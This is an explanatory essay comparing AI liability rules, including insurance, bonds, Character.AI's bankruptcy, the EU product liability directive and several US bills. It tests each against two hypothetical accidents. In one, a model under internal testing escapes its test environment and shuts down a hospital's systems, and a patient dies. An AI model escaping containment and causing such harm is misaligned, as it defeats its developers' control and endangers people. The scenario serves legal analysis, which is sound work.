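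The largest developers have much less insurance than a catastrophe would require. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of its sources said the real figure was much lower. In Ramakrishnan's example, the developer with $5 billion would choose the best safety programme only if it had another $32.5 billion of cover, priced according to the programme it chose. That is more than 100 times OpenAI's reported maximum.

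Insurers can pay one very large claim if they have many unrelated customers. They are much more worried that a single flaw in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. If the law required insurance that insurers weren't yet willing to sell, it would effectively ban release unless the government covered the largest losses. Trout has proposed that the government act as insurer of last resort for risks that private companies can't cover.

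### Bonds for Texas oil producers

A bond is money or a financial guarantee that a company provides in advance and the government can claim if the company doesn't meet its obligations. The best evidence on bonds comes from Texas, where small oil producers sometimes went out of business and left the state to plug their wells. Unplugged wells can leak into groundwater.

Starting in 2001, Texas phased in a rule requiring all producers to have a bond or similar guarantee. Many had previously paid a small fee instead. The amount usually ranged from $25,000 for a few wells to $250,000 for 100 or more. Most producers bought their bonds from insurers, which have a reason to charge more or refuse if they expect a producer to fail.

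In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), the economist Judson Boomhower studied the change. About 6% of producers left the market immediately. They were mostly small companies and were more likely than others to have poor environmental records. Among those that stayed, the smallest 80% cut oil production by about 5% on average, while the largest 20%, which produced most of the state's oil, didn't change theirs. Environmental outcomes improved sharply, including those related to groundwater contamination.

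This is stronger evidence than the chemical spill studies, because the rule took effect for different producers at different times and Boomhower could follow individual companies. It suggests that small companies had been taking risks because they didn't expect to pay for the damage, and that a modest bond can stop much of this risk-taking with little effect on the industry's output.

Bonds would suit small deployers best, such as a start-up that adapts an open-weights model into a companion app. A $5 million bond, the amount California requires for tests of self-driving cars, would give an injured family something to collect. But it would also keep out some careful start-ups that couldn't afford it, and it would cover almost none of the damage from a $200 billion catastrophe. The right amount would also be harder to set than for an oil or gas well, where the state knows roughly what plugging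 costs, because nobody knows how much harm a new companion app might do.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

An AI company can run out of money long before anything catastrophic happens. Character.AI, which was worth $1 billion in 2023, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put the company's debts at more than $50 million and reported that it blamed high development costs.

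The lawsuits against Character.AI probably weren't the main cause of its bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing 404 Media, reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, and that its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. In August it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

Character.ai's bankruptcy sales would raise only $44.7 million in cash, which is less than its debts. Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the app and its models with a bid worth over $32 million, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain other assets, according to the company's statement *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part of the larger bid was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai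 sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The bankruptcy court still has to approve both sales, at a hearing due on 7 and 8 December.

*Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that Megan Garcia had already settled and that the court dismissed her case in October. Families with unresolved claims are in a worse position, because a bankruptcy filing automatically pauses private lawsuits against the company, and people with injury claims normally get paid only after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy itself. These families may do better if the company had insurance that covers their claims, or if they can sue someone else. Judge Conway's decision to keep Google in the Garcia case therefore matters more, because Google could pay damages that Character.AI may not be able to.

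Strict liability would have made claims easier to win, but the winners would still have had to share the same $44.7 million with everyone else the company owed. Requiring the company to buy insurance or post a bond before it opened the app to teenagers would have helped them more.

The families probably can't turn to the new owner either. The company is selling its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), so creditors must seek payment from the proceeds. The contract signed in November also requires the court to find that the buyer has no liability for anything that happened between users and the chatbots before the sale, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. The buyer would get the app and some 21 million accounts, but not those of under-18s.

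State attorneys general have asked the judge to exclude sensitive data from the sale, along with the models trained on it. Jones supports the request because deleting children's chats doesn't remove what a model learned from them. But the models are part of what the buyer is paying for, so excluding them to protect those children's privacy could leave less money for injured users.

Some people, such as parents who have not yet found a dead child's conversations with a model, may not know they have a claim when a bankrupt developer sells its business. General Motors' bankruptcy offers them some hope. The company sold its business free and clear of claims in 2009, years before the public learned about its faulty ignition switches. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the sale did not protect the new company from many of the claims over the switches, because the old company knew or should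 have known about the defect and had not given the affected owners proper notice of the sale.

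## What would the new and proposed laws make developers pay for?

Most of the new and proposed laws could make a developer pay when a chatbot it has released injures a user, even if the developer was careful. Few clearly cover damage that a model does before release. So far, only a European directive on product liability and a short California statute are law. The directive's rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The rest are bills in Congress and the states, or drafts that campaigners have written for legislators to copy.

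The new and proposed laws can be compared using two hypothetical accidents. In the first, a woman asks a released chatbot how much of a common painkiller she can safely take. It recommends a dangerous dose, she takes it, and she suffers liver damage. In the second, a model being tested internally breaks out of its test environment and shuts down a hospital's computers for three days. A patient dies because her doctors can't see her records, and the hospital spends $40 million on recovery. In both cases, the developer took every precaution a court would expect, so an ordinary negligence claim would fail.

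### A defect, an injury or a catastrophe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, without proof of fault. It replaces the 1985 directive and defines products to include software, a point still disputed in American courts. It keeps the old test for a defect, which is whether the product provides the safety that people are entitled to expect. Under that test, courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses, the needs of its intended users, and whether it can keep learning after release.

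Only individuals can claim under the directive. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to belongings and data, except professional data and property used only for work.

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would create a federal right to sue over AI systems. Two of its four claims require proof that the developer failed to take reasonable care, either in designing the system or in giving instructions and warnings. A third covers broken promises about the product. The fourth imposes strict liability if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it. The developer would be liable even if it took "all possible care", a phrase from section 402A of the Second Restatement.

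The bill sets out what a plaintiff must show for a careless-design claim, which usually includes a reasonable alternative design. It gives no test of what makes a system defective for the strict claim, and that omission could decide the painkiller case. A judge who asked what ordinary consumers expect might well find the chatbot defective, but one who applied the alternative-design test would require the woman to describe a safer chatbot, and the strict claim would add little to the careless-design claim.

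One of Ramakrishnan's objections to product liability is that it draws attention away from the company's procedures. The bill addresses this by including the choice of training data, testing and auditing in its definition of "design".

New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 is stricter. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reports that chatbot providers would have a duty to ensure that their chatbots don't injure users, and would be liable even if they had taken all reasonable care. The bill covers general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as well as companion chatbots. An Assembly committee approved it five to one in October 2026, and it is now before the Appropriations Committee.

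Three campaign groups, including EPIC, wrote the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), the model that New Jersey followed. Its liability section makes a provider pay for any injury the chatbot causes a user, and never mentions a defect. Read literally, it would cover Ramakrishnan's example of the lawyer who asked about bridges, if a court found that the chatbot's answers had caused his death. A judge might still require a defect, because the same section calls chatbots products. New Jersey's sponsors have already changed other parts of the model, for instance cutting the time a company may keep chat logs from ten years to two.

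The Illinois General Assembly's *HB5044* (2026) has almost the same liability rule, but the House sent it back to the Rules Committee in March. NetChoice (2026), a trade group for internet companies, opposed the bill, arguing that AI systems aren't products and that Illinois can already deal with bad actors through its fraud and negligence laws. The complaint is fair against a rule with no defect requirement, since a developer could owe damages for an answer nobody would want changed. But negligence law would leave the woman with liver damage without compensation.

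The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, takes two approaches in its model bills of July 2026. One bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would classify frontier models as products, even when a developer provides them as a service. It keeps each state's tests for defects and adds factors for courts to weigh, including whether people could realistically have stopped the model, how well the developer guarded against misuse and theft, and how thoroughly it tested the model. Most of these factors concern how careful the developer was, so a careful developer would still have a good defence.

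The bill would also treat a model's output as part of the product. That would remove Judge Conway's distinction in *Garcia* between an app's features and the ideas it expresses, and developers would surely challenge this provision under the First Amendment.

The second model, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, requires no defect but applies only to catastrophes. It would declare the development, training and release of a frontier model an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. The developer would be strictly liable if its model caused any of the following:

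- at least 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of property damage.

The bill adds up the deaths and injuries that a developer's models cause over any twelve months, so they can come from separate events. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could plausibly cause 500 serious injuries in separate conversations. The ARCH Act might then cover the woman with liver damage, but only if she could prove the other 499 injuries as well as her own. One person could hardly do that, but the plaintiffs in a class action or a state attorney general might.

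### What the victim still has to prove

Under the European Union directive, the victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several rules make this considerably easier. If her claim is plausible, the developer must disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes a defect if the developer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. Once she establishes a defect, the court presumes it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer can rebut all of these presumptions.

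The woman in the example has a record of the conversation, and liver damage is an expected result of an overdose of a common painkiller. If the court accepted that the answer was an obvious malfunction, the developer would have to disprove the defect.

The AI LEAD Act contains a similar malfunction rule. If an accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, a court could infer a defect without knowing exactly what went wrong. Oddly, the bill applies this rule to the careless-design claim, where the plaintiff must also prove a lack of care, rather than to the strict claim, where it would help her most.

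The institute's product liability bill would require developers to keep test results, logs and incident reports for six years. If a developer couldn't produce these records, a court could assume that the records would have hurt its case. Ramakrishnan worries about developers' incentive not to test. This rule would reduce that incentive, because having no test results could hurt a developer in court as much as having bad ones.

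The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims can't prove carelessness or a defect when only a few companies can see the evidence. This is a good reason to remove both requirements. But the ARCH Act doesn't make causation easier to prove, and that may be the hardest part of a case about misuse. After an engineered epidemic, families would have to show that a particular model helped make the virus, without the help of a presumption like the European one.

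### Models that nobody has released

American product liability generally requires a sale or distribution, and some of the American proposals keep that limit. The AI LEAD Act defines "developer" broadly enough to include a company that builds a system for its own use. But a strict liability claim under the bill depends on whether the system was defective "at the time of sale or distribution", and a model still being tested has not been sold or distributed. The bill's rule on alternative designs uses the same phrase, so even a careless-design claim would be doubtful. The hospital would probably have to rely on state negligence law, which the bill leaves in place.

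New Jersey's bill protects users, and neither the hospital nor its patient was using the AI model. The campaigners' model bill defines a user as "any natural person". A lawyer for the patient's family would certainly quote that definition, but a court would probably take it to mean a person who uses the chatbot.

The European Union directive covers more, because it applies to products that a company has "put into service" as well as those it has placed on the market, and its definition of "manufacturer" includes a company that makes a product for its own use. A developer in Paris that used an unreleased model to write its software would probably be strictly liable if a defect in the model injured someone. It is less clear that a test counts as a use. The first use must also take place in the Union, so a developer that tested only in California could argue that the directive didn't apply,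 even if the hospital was in Paris. The patient's family could claim under the directive, but the hospital couldn't, because it is not an individual.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, might have helped the hospital. It covered harm caused by someone's fault in developing or using AI, and companies as well as individuals could have claimed under it. Victims would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so that October. The hospital would now depend on its own country's fault rules.

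The ARCH Act covers internal testing most clearly. Its liability rule applies to all catastrophic harm that a frontier model causes and does not mention release, though a developer could argue that "development, training, and release" means all three together. It is harder to tell whether the hospital is critical infrastructure. The federal definition covers systems so vital that losing them would debilitate the country, and the bill adds those that are equally vital to the state. A hospital group that treats half the state would probably qualify, but a small local hospital would not. One death and $40 million of costs are far below the other thresholds.

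Two recent proposals in Congress concern victims like the hospital. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The CLAIM Act, by the Democrat Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

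### Updates and open weights

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect arose after the product left its control. The European Union directive removes this defence for software that the manufacturer still controls, including when it failed to supply a safety update. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers therefore remains responsible for its chatbot as it changes. The directive also avoids the problem that California's jury instruction has with a chatbot's date of manufacture.

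Products already on the market when the new rules take effect stay under the 1985 directive. A developer might argue in 2028 that the old directive still covers its app because the app was released in 2025, however often it has changed since. A victim would answer that the app became a new product when the developer gave it a new model.

The 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass laws implementing the directive. A victim normally can't sue a private company under a directive alone, so in a country that misses the deadline she would depend on judges interpreting existing law in line with the directive. Countries generally can't make their rules on defective products stricter or looser than the directive's. They can still impose liability on other grounds, so a country could presumably pass something like the ARCH Act.

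The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A free release can still be commercial, as with the free shampoo in American law. A university's open model would usually be exempt, but a model that a company gave away to sell computing power might not be. A business that built an exempt model into its own product would be liable for the model's defects. Ramakrishnan's hobbyist would not be liable, because he put his small free app online without any commercial purpose.

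The ARCH Act has no exception for non-commercial releases, though it exempts accredited universities and any developer that has never used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. A frontier developer that released open weights would be liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe within five years, even if someone else had altered the model. The developer can't recall the copies, so the rule can only influence what the developer does before release.

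Under the institute's product liability bill, a developer is not liable as the manufacturer if someone else's substantial alteration caused the harm. But the exception doesn't cover changes the developer should have known the release would make possible, such as training away the safeguards. The AI LEAD Act has a similar exception for changes the developer did not authorise or reasonably anticipate. People routinely remove the safeguards from open models, so few developers could say they didn't anticipate it.

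Ball warns that any liability rule, even negligence, would in practice be close to strict liability for developers who release open weights. A plaintiff could always argue that keeping the weights private would have given the developer more control over the model. He may overstate this, because a jury could still decide that the benefits of an open release justified the risk.

### Which defences remain

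The European Union directive keeps a defence that could greatly weaken it. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product. Finland and Luxembourg rejected this defence under the old directive, and the new one lets countries keep rejecting it. A developer might use the defence whenever a model did something that no known test could have revealed, which is the case Weil most wants strict liability to cover.

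How far the defence protects developers depends on what counts as discovering a defect. In a 1995 German case much like *Escola*, a mineral water bottle with a hairline crack exploded and injured a child. The Federal Court of Justice refused the defence even if the bottler could not have found that crack, because the danger of cracks in reused bottles was well known. By the same reasoning, the painkiller chatbot's developer would lose, because it is well known that chatbots sometimes invent doses. The defence would be stronger for a model that behaved dangerously in a way nobody had seen before.

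A criminal's involvement doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes under the directive. If a defective safeguard let a thief use a model to empty someone's bank account, the developer couldn't reduce the compensation by the thief's share of the blame. But the directive covers financial loss only when it follows from a type of damage it lists, so this victim might still receive nothing.

Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from blaming the AI itself. It gives victims no new claim. Both of the institute's model bills contain a similar rule. The rule would make little difference in the two accidents, because the developers would defend themselves by pointing to the care they took.

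### Who pays, and who can pass on the cost

The texts differ on whether deployers are liable. New Jersey's bill would cover any business that makes a chatbot available, so a shop that added another company's chatbot to its website could be strictly liable for what the chatbot told customers. Under the Frontier AI Product Liability Act, a deployer, a distributor and the developer could each owe the victim the full amount if they helped cause the harm. The ARCH Act exempts deployers and makes only frontier developers pay.

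Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer that hadn't substantially modified or deliberately misused the system could be dismissed from the case if the developer was in court and able to pay. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would be liable in its place. A start-up that built its app on a foreign company's open weights might therefore owe everything that company would have owed. This would help victims only if the start-up had money or insurance.

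Contracts can shift the cost. The Future of Life Institute says frontier developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to smaller companies, which can do little to test or repair the models. Under the European directive, no contract can reduce what an injured person recovers, but companies can agree among themselves who bears the loss. The AI LEAD Act would ban terms that waive a right or "unreasonably" limit liability, both in contracts with deployers and in the terms users accept. Both of the institute's model bills would cancel promises by other companies in the chain to cover a frontier developer's liability.

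A ban on such promises protects small companies with little bargaining power, but it also prevents some useful agreements. For example, a developer that lets a large company retrain its model to control a power grid might reasonably insist that the company cover any damages from careless retraining, which would also give the company a reason to be careful. The ARCH Act would void that promise, although the company could still be sued under other laws.

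The ARCH Act's ban seems to cover insurance by accident. It cancels any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to "indemnify, defend, or hold harmless" a frontier developer for liability under the Act, and a liability insurance policy does that. Read literally, the bill would stop developers from insuring against the catastrophes it makes them pay for, and many victims would depend on that insurance. The institute's other bill avoids this problem because its ban covers only companies that helped to develop, distribute or deploy the model.

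### Proposals to limit liability

Ball's certification scheme would protect developers only from claims over customers' misuse. It would be voluntary, and several private bodies would compete to certify developers. Ball thinks a developer probably should be liable if its model escapes from a test and defrauds people, so the scheme would not protect the developer in the hospital case. It shouldn't protect the developer in the painkiller case either, because asking about a dose is not misuse. But OpenAI called Adam Raine's conversations "misuse", so the protection would depend heavily on how the scheme defined the word.

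Ball compares AI to the telephone network and the electricity supply. A victim of phone fraud can't sue the phone company, and Ball thinks no company could pay for all the harm people do with a technology that everyone uses. He also expects plaintiffs to sue whichever company is richest. His example is Manus, a Chinese start-up's AI agent that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus had harmed someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue, however small its part in the harm.

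The comparison works for ordinary tools, such as a model that helps a criminal write polite emails. It is weaker when the model plans and carries out the attack, because a phone company doesn't write the caller's script. Ball also points out that the government regulates many of these older industries heavily. Protection from lawsuits would therefore be reasonable only if the private certifiers were as demanding as those regulators, but developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. Ball proposes safeguards against this, but nobody has tested them on AI.

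Congress could also limit liability by overriding state law, known as pre-emption. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft in June 2026 that would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

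The phrase "targeting the development" would matter in court. The ARCH Act plainly targets development. New Jersey's bill is mostly about chatbots that people use, so it might survive. Ordinary negligence and product liability law apply to every industry, so a court would probably not treat them as targeting AI.

A Senate draft from September would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A duty of care resembles negligence, so if the draft also displaced state product liability law, victims could lose the strict liability claims they have now. By contrast, the AI LEAD Act would override only conflicting state laws and let states adopt stronger protections.

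None of the bills in Congress is likely to pass soon in its present form. Any that haven't passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and Durbin is leaving the Senate. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing new bills on company liability and independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

### The two accidents under each text

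The table assumes, as before, that both developers were careful. It also assumes that each accident happened where the law in question applies.

| Text | Chatbot gives a user a dangerous dose | Model under test shuts down a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| European Union directive | Developer probably pays | Patient's family might recover if the test was in Europe; the hospital can't |
| AI LEAD Act, strict claim | Developer pays if the court finds a defect | Probably no claim, because there was no sale or distribution |
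| AI LEAD Act, reasonable-care claims | No claim | No claim |
| New Jersey A5607 | Developer pays if the chatbot caused the injury | No claim, because the victims weren't users |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Uncertain, because the developer's care counts in its favour | Doubtful, because the bill has no clear rule for unreleased models |
| ARCH Act | No claim, unless injuries over twelve months reach a threshold | Developer pays if the hospital is critical infrastructure |
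| California AB 316 | No new claim | No new claim |
| Hawley and Murphy's hacking bill | No claim | Developer might pay |
| Ball's certification scheme | No protection for the developer, unless the question counts as misuse | No protection for the developer |
| House pre-emption draft | New Jersey's bill might survive | Could block the ARCH Act |

If the developers had been careless, the woman could also use the AI LEAD Act's reasonable-care claims, and the patient's family could sue for negligence under state law. The hospital would still have trouble recovering its $40 million because that loss is purely financial. The AI LEAD Act counts financial injury as harm, but that doesn't help the hospital if the Act doesn't cover unreleased models.

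Congress could close that gap by adding the European phrase "put into service" to the strict liability claim. It would also need to state whether a test counts as putting a model into service.
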